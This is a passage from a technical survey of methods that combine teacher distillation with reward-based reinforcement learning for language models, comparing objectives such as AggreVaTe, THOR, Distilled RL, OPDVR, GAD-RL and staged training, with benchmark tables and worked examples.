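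Czarnecki and colleagues tested the method in a corridor of 11 cells, with a reward of 1 at the right end and −1 at the left. With an optimal teacher, the student learned fastest by far when it copied the teacher's actions. The value reward was slower but still beat learning without a teacher. When the teacher always went left and gave misleading values, every copying method failed, but the student with the value reward still learned to go right.

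The value reward may speed up learning less than this suggests, because of how the terms cancel. If a policy gradient sums the shaped rewards from token t to the end of the answer, the result is

r(y) − V(sₜ)

This is ordinary policy gradient with the teacher's value as a baseline, so only the noise changes. GRPO wouldn't get even that benefit if it used each answer's total shaped reward. All answers in a group share a prompt, so shaping shifts their rewards by the same amount, and the shift disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. To gain more from the teacher's values, the student has to use them in place of more distant rewards, which can change the policy it learns.

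### Letting the teacher's value replace the future

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) presents an extreme version of this approach, called AggreVaTe. The student acts until a random moment and tries an action, then the expert finishes the task. The outcome estimates how good that action is when the expert takes over afterwards. The student trains on all the data collected so far to choose the action with the best estimated outcome.

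AggreVaTe addresses a weakness of DAgger, which treats all disagreements with the expert as equally serious. In Ross and Bagnell's example, a student learning to drive beside a cliff may find that driving over the edge makes the expert easy to imitate, because the expert then just goes straight. AggreVaTe avoids this because it judges an action by the result the expert would get afterward, and that result is terrible once the car has gone over the edge.

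With enough data and rounds of training, the student's expected reward is at least the expert's minus nε, where n is the number of steps and ε is the average reward lost per step by not choosing the best action. An action's value here is the expected reward if the expert takes over after it. When ε is zero, the student is at least as good as the expert, and it may be better because it can improve on the expert's choice at each step.

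This still doesn't guarantee the best policy. The teacher in the earlier example chooses equally between a safe method, with a reward of 0.6, and a hard method at which it succeeds 1% of the time, so its average reward is 0.305. AggreVaTe compares 0.6 with 0.01 and always picks the safe method, which almost doubles the teacher's reward. But a student that learned to carry out the hard method could get a reward of 1. The teacher's value for the hard method is low because it is calculated with the teacher carrying out the method.

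The opposite error occurs when the expert is better than any policy the student can represent. Ross and Bagnell describe an expert that takes a short, narrow road between cliffs. The student can't drive that road safely, but could reach the goal by a longer one. AggreVaTe trains it to take the narrow road, where it eventually falls. The student in the two-route example from *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* loses reward for the same reason.

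Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, place AggreVaTe and reinforcement learning on a single scale. Their method, THOR, maximises the shaped reward over the next k steps:

E[ r₁ + … + rₖ + V(sₖ₊₁) − V(s₁) ]

This is the version without discounting. With k = 1 it is AggreVaTe, and when k covers the whole task, it is ordinary reinforcement learning with a shaped reward. In the example above, k = 2 is enough for the student's objective to reflect that the hard method can earn a reward of 1.

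Sun and colleagues show how badly an agent can perform when it looks only one step ahead with a flawed value function. In their example, the agent moves between good states, which have a cost of 0, and bad states, which have a cost of 1 per step. The estimated future cost is just above 0.5 for the good states and just below 0.5 for the bad ones. These estimates are off by only about 0.5, but they make the bad states look better, so the agent chooses a bad state at every step.

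For value estimates within ε of the optimal values, they bound the gap between THOR's policy and the best one by

2εγᵏ / (1 − γᵏ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this is 198ε for k = 1, 19ε for k = 10 and 1.2ε for k = 100. The proof assumes that one policy can be optimal over the next k steps from every state at once. This is a strong assumption, because the best second step in one window may not be the best first step in the next.

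In the experiments, Sun and colleagues estimated the values from recorded demonstrations alone, so the estimates were inaccurate. On simulated robots, AggreVaTe learned very little, and THOR needed k to be about 20% to 30% of the task's length to perform well. On Acrobot, a two-jointed arm that has to swing itself up, windows of 50 and 100 steps out of 200 clearly outperformed reinforcement learning without the teacher's values. Even with k equal to the task's full length, shaping improved the results on the simulated robots. The results are averages over 25 runs.

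### What carries over to language models

A language model almost never gets the same long prefix twice, and it uses the same parameters for every prefix, so the tabular convergence proof doesn't apply. An update that brings the student closer to the teacher at one prefix can move it away at another, so updates on the student's rollouts may no longer lower the loss on the teacher's rollouts.

Shared parameters could also cause the kind of cycling seen in the two-move game. Unlike the student in that game, a language model can see its whole prefix, but a small model may still be unable to respond differently to two similar prefixes. Nobody appears to have tested for this in joint training. KDRL's runs are short and give the teacher's term a small weight, so they are poor tests for a slow cycle.

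The guarantee for potential-based rewards carries over to language models much better. The potential terms cancel within a single answer, so the guarantee doesn't require repeated prefixes or separate parameters. It holds even with noisy estimates of the teacher's value, as long as the same estimate for each prefix is used in the rewards for both the token before it and the token after it, and doesn't depend on what the student writes next.

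Those estimates require a lot of computation. Sampling eight teacher continuations from every prefix of a 1,000-token answer would mean generating 8,000 in total. Each estimate could still have a standard error of 0.18, which is probably larger than the effect of most single tokens. Estimating the value only every 100 tokens reduces the number of continuations to about 80, but then all the tokens in each 100-token stretch share one score.

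With short planning windows, the student again depends on the teacher's accuracy. Without discounting, the argument of Sun and colleagues implies that a student planning an answer of n tokens in blocks of k falls short of the optimum by at most 2ε(⌈n/k⌉ − 1), where ε is the largest error in the teacher's values. For 1,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.2 with blocks of 500 tokens and 1.8 with blocks of 100. The second bound guarantees nothing when the reward lies between 0 and 1, because the gap cannot exceed 1 anyway.

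Two papers already apply parts of these methods to language models. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) has a teacher finish the student's partial answers and scores the results with a checker, much as AggreVaTe does, but uses the scores to train the teacher. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) rewards tokens for changes in estimated prefix value, and learns these estimates from the outcomes of the policy that wrote the answers. The estimates therefore reflect what that policy can finish, which avoids the narrow-road problem, but they contain no knowledge from a stronger teacher. THOR's theory predicts that a student learns faster with short windows and reaches higher final performance with long ones. A direct test would train the same student on a teacher's prefix values with several window lengths.

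## Letting the reward decide when the teacher is followed

A joint objective adds the teacher's score to every token, even where the teacher and the checker disagree. In those cases, the reward and the teacher's term push the token's probability in opposite directions. Several recent methods use the reward to set the teacher's weight instead of keeping it fixed.

### How often the two signals conflict

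*When to Follow the Teacher* reports a direct test of a teacher's advice. In each of 512 answers by Qwen3-1.7B, the experimenters found the token on which the student and its 4-billion-parameter teacher disagreed most, replaced it with the teacher's most likely token, and let the student finish the answer. This turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. The teacher was still useful overall, since ordinary distillation from it raised the student's score on the 2024 AIME from 15% to 32%. But a single token from the teacher can start the student on a path that only the teacher could complete, as in the earlier example with two routes to a solution.

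Adding a reward to the loss doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a student succeeds on 90% of attempts by a safe route and 10% by a difficult one, and takes the difficult route 10% of the time, so its overall success rate is 82%. The teacher succeeds on 90% of attempts by either route and takes the difficult one 90% of the time. If the teacher's term is forward KL, a small step on the joint objective lowers the student's success rate whenever the weight on that term is above 0.26. *When to Follow the Teacher* proves that for any fixed weight, there is a version of this example in which the step lowers the student's success rate.

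The simplest joint objective gives the reward and the teacher equal weight. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this 1:1 mix with each of its two components alone and with the paper's own method, Distilled RL. The teacher, Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO, averages 59.0% on the paper's ten mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Before | GRPO | Distillation | 1:1 mix | Distilled RL |
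|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.7 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 36.5 | 40.0 |

With the mix, the student improved quickly and then declined late in training. The mix also reduced variety, with Qwen3-4B averaging 62.6% pass@16 on six competitions, compared with 66.6% under GRPO alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that rapid imitation holds the student near a point set by the teacher. The formula for π* is consistent with this, since at β = 1 a pass-or-fail reward multiplies the teacher's odds of success by only 2.7. KDRL's fixed weight on the teacher was 500 times smaller than this β.

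Equal weights can do slightly better than distillation alone. With a different teacher of almost the same accuracy, the 1:1 mix took the DeepSeek student to 39.5%, compared with 38.8% for distillation. But *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* also tested the mix on two other pairs of models, and the mix scored slightly below distillation alone on both.

### Distilled RL: dividing the credit for a success

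Distilled RL has no separate teacher term. Each answer gets its GRPO advantage Âᵢ, and the teacher only affects how an answer's tokens share it. Token t gets the weight wₜ Âᵢ, where

ρₜ = T(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ), limited to the range from 1/3 to 3

wₜ = ρₜ / (geometric mean of ρ over the answer) if Âᵢ > 0, and wₜ = 1 otherwise

Suppose a successful answer has four tokens, with ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 4. Clipping lowers the last ratio to 3, so that a token the teacher strongly favours can't dominate the update. Dividing each ratio by their geometric mean, 0.78, then gives weights of 0.64 for the first three tokens and 3.83 for the last. Without this normalisation, successful answers would get too little credit compared with the penalty for failed ones, because log-ratios are negative on average. Removing it lowered average scores by 1.2 to 1.5 points.

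The reset to 1 for failed answers matters more. When the advantage is negative, a high ratio would increase the penalty on the tokens the teacher favours, and the student would learn to avoid them. Without the reset, Qwen3-4B averaged 50.2%, far below GRPO alone.

Using all three parts, Wang and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 46.33% to 58.96%. That is 2.99 points above distillation, 1.56 above GRPO and almost exactly the teacher's score.

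The weights also pass on information that the reward doesn't contain. In a test of this, the teacher was a copy of the student, with its sampling temperature set to make its choices less random whenever the student's entropy was above 0.5 and more random otherwise. The student's entropy moved toward 0.5 under Distilled RL and under distillation, but not under GRPO. A student can pick up unhelpful habits in the same way. After training with a length penalty, the 8-billion-parameter teacher was just as accurate but wrote answers about 14% shorter. Its student's average dropped to 56.9%, slightly below GRPO alone.

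If every rollout in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, so the teacher's weights, which multiply the advantages, have no effect. Even so, such groups became rare faster than they did under GRPO or distillation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reasoning patterns that the student learned on other prompts.

Where training ends up depends on whether any policy can succeed every time. The weights always lie between 1/9 and 9, so the update still pushes the probability of tokens up in successful answers and down in failed ones. If a policy always succeeds, every advantage is zero and the update leaves it unchanged.

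If even the best policy sometimes fails, the weights can change the policy that training converges to. Suppose an agent chooses between two tools. The first works 60% of the time and the second 50%, but the teacher picks the second 90% of the time. Each answer contains one other token, on which the agent and the teacher agree. A success with the first tool then gets less credit than a success with the second, while failures with either tool are penalized equally. With large groups, training converges to a policy that picks the first tool only about 20% of the time and succeeds on 52% of attempts, whereas ordinary GRPO would learn to pick it every time.

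### Gates: using the teacher only when it agrees with the outcome

*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* keeps the log-ratio dₜ as the token's weight but removes it when its sign contradicts the checker. Its method, OPDVR, uses these weights:

Correct answer: max(0, dₜ)

Incorrect answer: min(0, dₜ)

In the x² = 9 example, the teacher's log-ratio of −0.69 would lower the probability of "3" even in an answer that went on to give both solutions. The gate cancels that penalty. For a 4-billion-parameter student, the gate removed about half of all tokens throughout training.

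That student averaged 42.0% on six benchmarks before training, and its teacher, the same model after GRPO, averaged 50.4%. Distillation raised the student's average to 47.8%, and OPDVR raised it to 49.1%. As a control, the experimenters reversed the gate to keep only the tokens OPDVR drops, which raised the average to only 44.6%. The gain from OPDVR therefore doesn't come simply from training on fewer tokens.

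The control kept only updates that went against the checker, yet the student still improved by 2.6 points. The teacher's scores must therefore contain useful information about individual tokens that the result of the whole answer doesn't show, and a gate discards some of it. *GIFT* (2026) instead selects tokens by comparing the gradients of the reward and of distillation. It prioritizes the part of the teacher's gradient at right angles to the reward's, because the reward can't supply that direction.

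When every rollout fails, OPDVR still lowers the probability of tokens that the student writes more often than the teacher would. It never directly raises the probability of a better token, so the freed probability goes to tokens that were already likely under the student. A variant, GRPD, replaces the correct-or-incorrect label with the sign of the GRPO advantage and makes no update in this case. In a comparison on another dataset, GRPD averaged 49.4%, Distilled RL 48.7%, distillation 48.4% and GRPO 44.8%.

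OPDVR can stop well short of the best policy, because all its weights are zero once the student matches the teacher. Suppose only A counts as correct in the running example. Updates stop when the student gives A at least 10% of the time, B at most 80% and C at most 10%. Always answering A and copying the teacher both meet these conditions, so a student that copies the teacher gets no update toward always answering A. The paper includes an example in which the student ends up better than its teacher, but that student was already better at the start and training doesn't change it.

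OPDVR has a stronger guarantee if the teacher's probability for each token is proportional to π(a | s) exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the student's chance of success after that token. A small enough step then never lowers the success rate or moves the student away from the teacher. This is a strong assumption, because the teacher must rank tokens by how likely the student is to succeed after them. A more accurate teacher doesn't necessarily do so, as the example with the difficult route shows.

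*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (RG-OPD) applies its gate to whole answers. It keeps an answer with a positive advantage if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and any other answer if the teacher gives it a lower probability. The student then trains with reverse KL on every token of the remaining answers. This preserves the teacher's scores for tokens the student didn't write. However, a failed answer that passes the gate can still contain tokens that the KL term makes more likely.

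With a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, RG-OPD raised the average on six benchmarks from 44.0% under ordinary reverse KL to 46.9%, and from 50.9% to 53.7% with a longer limit on answers. The student's instruction-following score fell from 52.1% before training to 48.6%, although ordinary reverse KL lowered it further.

RG-OPD continues to train when every rollout fails because it treats zero advantages as negative. But advantages are also zero when every rollout succeeds. The update therefore treats a student that always answers correctly like one that always fails and pulls it back toward the teacher, so the best policy is not a fixed point. Gating on correctness instead of the advantage would fix this, but the loss contains no reward, so it still could not lead the student beyond a teacher it had matched.

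### Weakening the teacher as the student improves

A teacher's advice can become less reliable during training even though the teacher doesn't change. *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in models that transcribe images of documents. Some words in the images had a wrong letter, which the student was supposed to copy rather than fix. The teacher was a version of the same model trained to copy text, and it saw the correct transcription instead of the image.

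In the altered words, the teacher's first choice was wrong for 9.5% of the tokens that a student trained only with GRPO had transcribed correctly after 100 training steps, and for 42.9% after 300. One possible reason is that the student had begun to spell out altered words in small pieces, using nearly four tokens per word instead of 1.2, so the teacher had to continue unfamiliar prefixes.

Their method, GAD-RL, runs GRPO throughout and adds a forward-KL term to it. This term is switched off for any group with an answer that scores at least 0.95. For other groups, its weight depends on the average reward R:

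λ (e^(−3R) − e^(−3)) / (1 − e^(−3))

The teacher's weight is λ when the average reward is 0, 18% of λ when the reward is 0.5, and 2% of λ when it is 0.9. The table shows the percentage of altered words that Qwen3.5-2B copied correctly on a benchmark of academic pages.

| Training | Correct |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.5 |
| Teacher at a fixed weight | 55.5 |
| Teacher's weight falling steadily to zero | 56.9 |
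| Teacher only on answers scoring below 0.5 | 57.8 |
| GAD-RL | 59.9 |

Halving the fixed weight or multiplying it by five or ten gave worse results than GRPO alone, whereas GAD-RL still reached 58.8% with ten times its usual λ. With a second student model, the fixed weight lowered the score from 52.6% to 41.7%, while GAD-RL raised it to 56.4%. All of this evidence comes from transcription, where partial credit gives a smooth measure of progress. With pass-or-fail rewards, a single success would turn off the teacher's guidance for the whole group.

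GAD-RL relies on the teacher most when every rollout scores zero, which is also when GRPO provides no learning signal. It multiplies each token's loss by the student's probability for the teacher's most likely token. This weighting made training more stable, and removing it lowered the score to 56.0%, but it also weakens the training signal toward tokens that the student almost never writes.

Other methods use the teacher only in this situation, as one of KDRL's masks does. SKALD, described in *GIFT*, falls back on distillation when all the rewards in a group are equal. RSTG, described by Wang and colleagues, also fine-tunes the student on correct answers written by the teacher. Of these methods, only RSTG can train the student on a solution it would never have sampled.

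The best policy is a fixed point of GAD-RL if it earns a reward of at least 0.95 on every prompt, because the teacher's term is then off. If the best achievable reward were 0.6, the teacher's term would keep 12% of its weight and could still shift the final policy, though with λ at 0.005 the shift would usually be small. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) avoids this shift by permanently withdrawing the teacher once the student's estimated competence reaches a threshold, then training on the reward alone. In its experiments with agents, students whose teacher stayed to the end levelled off near the teacher's performance.

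### Weighting advice by its effect on the student

The method in *When to Follow the Teacher*, Advantage-Based On-Policy Distillation, addresses the difficult-route problem directly. It values a token by Q(s, a), the expected reward when the student, not the teacher, finishes the answer. With V(s) now standing for the student's expected reward before the choice, the student maximises at each prefix

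Σ T(a | s) [Q(s, a) − V(s)] log π(a | s)

with the bracket held fixed during the update. This is forward-KL distillation with each of the teacher's tokens multiplied by its advantage. The update raises tokens that help the student and lowers those that don't, and in both cases the teacher's probability sets the strength. In the running example, the logits of the untrained student change as follows.

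| Answer | Policy gradient | Forward KL | Advantage-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.078 |
| B | 0.121 | 0.51 | 0.218 |
| C | −0.129 | −0.60 | −0.296 |

The advantage-weighted update raises A almost ten times as much as policy gradient does. It differs from forward KL later in training, once the student has copied the teacher. Forward KL then makes no further change, but the advantage-weighted update still raises A by 0.042 and B by 0.016 and lowers C by 0.058.

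Measuring Q directly would mean trying each of the teacher's tokens and having the student finish the answer many times. The paper avoids this by estimating the objective from ordinary rollouts. For an answer with reward r and a baseline b, the contribution of token t is

(r − b) [ (T(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ)) log π(aₜ | sₜ) − Σ T(a | sₜ) log π(a | sₜ) ]

The importance weight T/π corrects for sampling tokens from the student instead of the teacher, so the first term estimates the part of the objective that depends on Q. The second term estimates the part that depends on V, and subtracting the two cancels the baseline. After a successful answer, the update makes the student's tokens more likely and the teacher's alternatives less likely. After a failed answer it does the reverse, so the teacher's alternatives can replace tokens that led to the failure.

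If every rollout fails, though, r and b are both zero, so there is no update. The experimenters also cap the ratio at 4 to limit noise. The cap limits how much the teacher can help with rare tokens, because no token's coefficient can exceed four times its value under policy gradient. In the example, the cap reduces A's push from 0.078 to 0.029.

The paper proves that a sufficiently small exact step never lowers the expected reward. At any prefix, the updated student's average advantage, measured against the old student, is

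Forward KL: η E_T[A] / (1 + η)

Advantage-weighted: η E_T[A²] / (1 + η E_T[A])

Here η is the step size, A is the advantage Q − V, and E_T is an average over the teacher's tokens. The first expression is negative if the teacher's typical token hurts the student. The second can't be negative, because it contains a square and the small step keeps its denominator positive. It is zero only when every token the teacher might choose has zero advantage. With exact updates and separate parameters for every prefix, the student therefore can't settle at a policy that one of the teacher's tokens would improve. The student can end at the best policy if the teacher gives that policy's tokens some probability, and this doesn't depend on β.

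In the main mathematics experiment, with Qwen3-1.7B as the student, the method scored 78.4% on held-out problems, compared with 73.2% for forward-KL distillation, 72.8% for KDRL and 71.8% for GRPO. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 35.0%, compared with 32.6% for the better form of distillation. In programming, it had the best pass@1 on one benchmark (74.4%), but GRPO had a higher pass@10. The methods used different sampling settings, so small differences in score may not be due to the objectives.

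### TGRL: comparing two policies

In *TGRL*, Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023) instead judge the teacher by whether training with it beats training without it. They developed their method, Teacher Guided Reinforcement Learning, for control tasks such as turning a pen in a robot hand by touch alone. It trains two policies side by side. The auxiliary policy maximises only the task reward, while the main policy is also penalised for departing from the teacher. The main policy must earn at least as much task reward as the auxiliary one.

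The weight on the teacher is α/(1 + λ), where α is its maximum and λ is at least zero. After each round of training, λ changes according to

λ ← λ − μ [J(main) − J(auxiliary)]

where J is the expected task reward and μ is a step size. If the main policy is ahead, λ falls and the teacher gains weight. If the auxiliary policy is ahead, the teacher loses weight. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with bounded rewards and penalties, solving this adjustable problem also solves the original one with the constraint.

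In the running example, TGRL's penalty is the cross-entropy H(π, T), which favours the teacher's most likely answer. With α = 1, the main policy settles on B and earns 0.6. If the auxiliary policy discovers A and overtakes the main policy, λ grows. Once λ passes 4.2, the teacher's weight drops below 0.19 and the main policy does better by switching to A. But if the auxiliary policy never finds A, λ does not grow and the main policy stays with B. TGRL can therefore reach the best policy when reward training alone would find it, and the teacher's role is to speed up the search.

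When every rollout of both policies fails, the policies' scores are equal and λ stays the same. The teacher's penalty still applies, so the main policy keeps learning from the teacher. In the pen task, training on reward alone took a long time to converge and imitation fell far short of the teacher, while TGRL solved the task in a reasonable number of attempts.

Each policy collects half of the rollouts, and both learn from all of them, so a success by one can help the other. Doing the same with a language model would require training two models and correcting for the rollouts they share. TGRL also uses one λ for every situation, so a teacher that is reliable in algebra and misleading in geometry would get the same weight in both.

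## Distilling first and rewarding later: the order of training stages

A simpler plan than adjusting the teacher's weight is to have the student learn from the teacher first, then train on the task reward alone. The teacher then no longer affects which policy is best in the second stage. The first stage still matters because the distilled student generates the answers that the reward scores.

### A better starting point for the same objective

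In the running example, copying the teacher raises the student's probability of A from 0.01 to 0.10, so the share of groups of eight that contain an A rises from 8% to 57%. For the untrained student, the first step of exact policy gradient mostly raises B. After the student has copied the teacher, that first step raises A's logit by 0.042 and B's by 0.016.

This greatly affects how fast the student learns. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, a student that starts as a copy of the teacher gives A more than half the time after a little over 20 steps. An untrained student needs more than 1,000, because B's probability grows first and A's falls to about 0.25% before it recovers. Copying the teacher with forward KL takes a few dozen steps of the same size.

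A joint objective with a fixed weight has to trade faster initial learning against a higher final reward. With reverse KL and β = 1, the initial push on A is 0.041, compared with 0.008 for policy gradient, but the student ends at an expected reward of 0.627. With β = 0.05, it ends at 0.999, but the initial push is only 0.010. Distilling first and then training on the reward avoids this trade-off, as long as the teacher sometimes writes A.

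### Two stages against a weighted sum

*Sequential Beats Joint* (Li, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) makes the most direct claim for separate stages. It found that on-policy distillation followed by reward training reached higher accuracy than the joint combinations it tested. *Residual Advantage* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and REINFORCE++, a policy gradient method. Its two-stage run made one pass through the data for distillation and one for reward training. The last row of the table shows the paper's own method, which uses the teacher and the reward in a single stage.

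| Training | Average accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 25.67 | 39.44 |
| Weighted sum, β = 0.2 | 26.14 | 39.94 |
| Distillation, then reward | 28.39 | 43.61 |
| Residual Advantage with reward | 29.25 | 45.20 |

The weighted sum scored slightly lower with weights of 0.05 and 0.6 than with 0.2, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain its result. But the single-stage method had higher average accuracy than the two-stage run with every random seed, although their pass@8 results overlapped. Separate stages therefore worked better here than a plain weighted sum, but not better than every method that uses both signals together.

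*OPDSearch+* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap on questions that require a search engine. The student, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote its own queries and read the results, while a larger, unmodified model scored the student's tokens. The second stage was GRPO, with a reward mostly for exactly correct answers. The scores are percentages averaged over seven question sets.

| Training | 14B teacher | 7B teacher |
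|---|---|---|
| Teacher itself | 39.85 | 30.84 |
| Distillation only | 36.55 | 33.11 |
| Distillation, then reward | 44.02 | 42.05 |
| Both at once | 36.60 | not reported |

Reward training alone reached 35.24%, so the 7B teacher and the student distilled from it were both worse at the task than a student trained without a teacher. After the reward stage, however, the distilled student finished almost seven points ahead of reward training alone. The teacher helped by passing on its search behaviour. After distillation from the 14B teacher, the student searched 2.7 times per question instead of 3.5, and its token choices were more varied.

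The joint result is weaker evidence. Ye and colleagues attribute it to interference between the objectives, but they report only one weight, 1.0, and the score almost matches that of distillation alone. The teacher's term probably overwhelmed the reward, and a smaller weight might have done better.

### Which distilled student learns most from the reward

The student that scores highest after distillation does not always score highest after reinforcement learning. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prepared students in several ways and then gave them all the same GRPO stage. In the text experiment, a Qwen3-8B student with no preparation averaged 36.5% on eight mathematics benchmarks before GRPO and 51.9% after it. On-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B raised the starting score only to 37.0%, but GRPO then raised it to 59.2%. A student that had imitated the teacher's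 correct answers started higher, at 37.8%, but finished at 47.5%, below the student with no preparation.

Pass@k before the reward stage would not have predicted this result, because the two students' scores were almost equal. On 1,024 training problems, the unprepared student solved 80.4% at least once in 64 attempts, and the distilled student 80.0%. Dong and colleagues suggest that on-policy distillation brings the student's whole distribution closer to the teacher's while keeping alternatives available. The distilled student's entropy was 1.05 at words that often mark a reasoning step, such as "therefore" and "suppose", compared with 0.24 after imitation.

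They also compared the two KL divergences on Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads images as well as text. All the distillation runs in this table used the teacher's full token distributions, and the scores are averages over twenty benchmarks.

| Preparation | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Imitation of the teacher's text | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Teacher's prefixes, forward KL | 56.1 | 59.2 |
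| Teacher's prefixes, reverse KL | 57.1 | 61.9 |
| Student's prefixes, reverse KL | 60.7 | 63.0 |
| Student's prefixes, forward KL | 60.2 | 64.9 |

On the student's own prefixes, reverse KL gave higher scores before reward training, but forward KL gave higher final scores on 14 of the 20 benchmarks. Forward KL also left the student with higher entropy. This fits the running example, where forward KL's first push on A is nearly three times as large as reverse KL's, so a student trained with forward KL is likely to keep more of A if it stops before fully copying its teacher.

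With forward KL on the teacher's prefixes, the student finished below the one with no preparation. Entropy can't be the whole explanation either. The student that imitated text had the lowest entropy but gained the most from the reward, 8.4 points, partly because it had more to recover. Dong and colleagues list one random seed for each stage, so forward KL's 1.8-point lead could be partly due to chance.

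*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) found the same reversal, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. After training with reverse KL on its own prefixes, the student scored about 45% on MATH500, and GRPO then lowered this to about 36%. After forward KL, the student scored about 40%, and GRPO raised this to about 45%. Forward KL followed by GRPO therefore gave the better final score, but it only matched what reverse KL had reached without any reward.

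Two other comparisons favour forward KL, but their implementations of reverse KL make them harder to interpret. *OPD Before RL* (2026), which prepares students for rewards based on written grading criteria, found higher scores and entropy with forward KL. Its reverse-KL version differentiates the k3 estimator, whose average gradient is that of forward KL in the form that Xu and colleagues analysed, so the comparison may be between a precise and a noisy estimate of the same gradient.

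In *OPDSearch+*, two of four alternatives meant to resemble reverse KL broke down within about 20 steps. Ye and colleagues' formula for their reverse-KL surrogate multiplies a sampled token's gradient by π/T − 1. On average, this gives half the gradient of Σ π²/T, which penalises tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability much more heavily than reverse KL does. Their most stable alternative reached 47.0% on validation questions, compared with 49.3% for forward KL.

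### Spending checked examples on the teacher first

If problems with checkable answers are scarce, a developer must also decide which model to train on them. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from LinkedIn, argues for training the teacher, because a stronger model finds successful answers more often and so can learn more from the same rewards. The teacher can then pass on what it learned to the student through token-level scores.

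They first train the teacher with GRPO, then train the student with forward KL on the teacher's answers, followed by reverse KL on its own answers. The forward KL stage moves the student towards text the teacher might write, which makes the log-ratios in the reverse KL stage less extreme. The table shows results for a Qwen3-1.7B student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, each averaged over 16 samples per problem.

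| Training | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9 | 19.8 |
| Full sequence | 79.3 | 25.2 |
| Without GRPO on the teacher | 71.5 | 15.0 |
| Without the forward-KL stage | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| Without on-policy distillation | 76.0 | 22.4 |

Without GRPO on the teacher, distillation did worse than training the small student directly, so the teacher's size alone did not explain the gain. The ranking was the same for a Llama student with a 70-billion-parameter teacher. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, the full sequence reached 91.2%, compared with 87.9% for GRPO on the student and 87.5% for distillation from a teacher without GRPO.

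Sang and colleagues also tested a final reward stage on the student. They used half the problems for the teacher and distillation, which brought the student to 75.4% on MATH. GRPO on the other half then raised it to 78.5%. Further training on the first half reached only 75.7%, likely because the student had already learned most of what it could from those problems through its teacher. Using the second half for the teacher instead scored 0.8 points higher, but that difference is within the uncertainty of the scores.

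### Withdrawing the teacher gradually

A gradual transition keeps some of the teacher's guidance while the reward takes over. In *SAF-OPD*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) began by diagnosing the problems with adding a GRPO advantage and a teacher log-ratio with equal weight. Most log-ratios were near zero, but the largest they inspected had a magnitude of 20.4, compared with 2.5 for the largest accompanying GRPO advantage. A few tokens could therefore dominate an update. The student's entropy also dropped early and stayed low.

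Their method, SAF, keeps only the 20% of tokens in each answer with the largest log-ratios in magnitude and gives each of them the weight

Âᵢ + w(s) × 0.1 × tanh(dₜ)

where s is the training step. The other tokens keep the weight Âᵢ. The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so the teacher can never add or subtract more than 0.1. The factor w rises from zero over at most 100 steps. It stops rising early if the student's KL to the teacher has fallen by 20%, and then declines steadily to zero at the end of training.

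The table gives average scores for three Qwen3 students whose 30-billion-parameter teacher scores 59.3% in mathematics and 68.8% in programming.

| Student and task | GRPO | Distillation | Fixed sum | SAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, mathematics | 44.1 | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.9 |
| 4B, mathematics | 44.3 | 44.1 | 44.4 | 45.9 |
| 1.7B, mathematics | 25.4 | 24.0 | 24.6 | 26.5 |
| 8B, programming | 60.7 | 63.1 | 61.7 | 63.4 |
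| 4B, programming | 60.5 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| 1.7B, programming | 45.5 | 51.8 | 50.9 | 51.4 |

Withdrawing the teacher did not help in the last row, where distillation alone scored highest. That student was still 17 points below its teacher, and reward training without a teacher had raised its score by only two points, so it probably still had more to learn from the teacher than from the reward. However, the distillation runs used separate training settings, so the 0.4-point difference is hard to interpret.

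For the 4B student in mathematics, limiting the log-ratios without withdrawing the teacher gave 44.4%, no better than the fixed sum. Adding the decline raised the score to 45.2%, and the full method reached 45.9%. But requiring a 30% fall in KL instead of 20% lowered the score to 44.5%, so the result was about as sensitive to this setting as to the withdrawal itself.

### A rule for retiring the teacher

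A fixed schedule doesn't adjust to when a particular student stops benefiting from the teacher. *RetireOPD* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains the student on the reward and the teacher's scores together, then permanently drops the teacher's term once two conditions hold: the average log-ratio has stopped moving towards zero, and the student's recent success rate is at least 90% of the teacher's. The method checks both conditions every five steps.

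A first-order calculation explains the first condition. Let g be the gradient of the expected reward and h the gradient of the student's distance from the teacher. A joint step of size η moves the parameters by η(g − λh), which changes the two quantities by approximately

Reward: η(‖g‖² − λ g·h)

Distance: η(g·h − λ‖h‖²)

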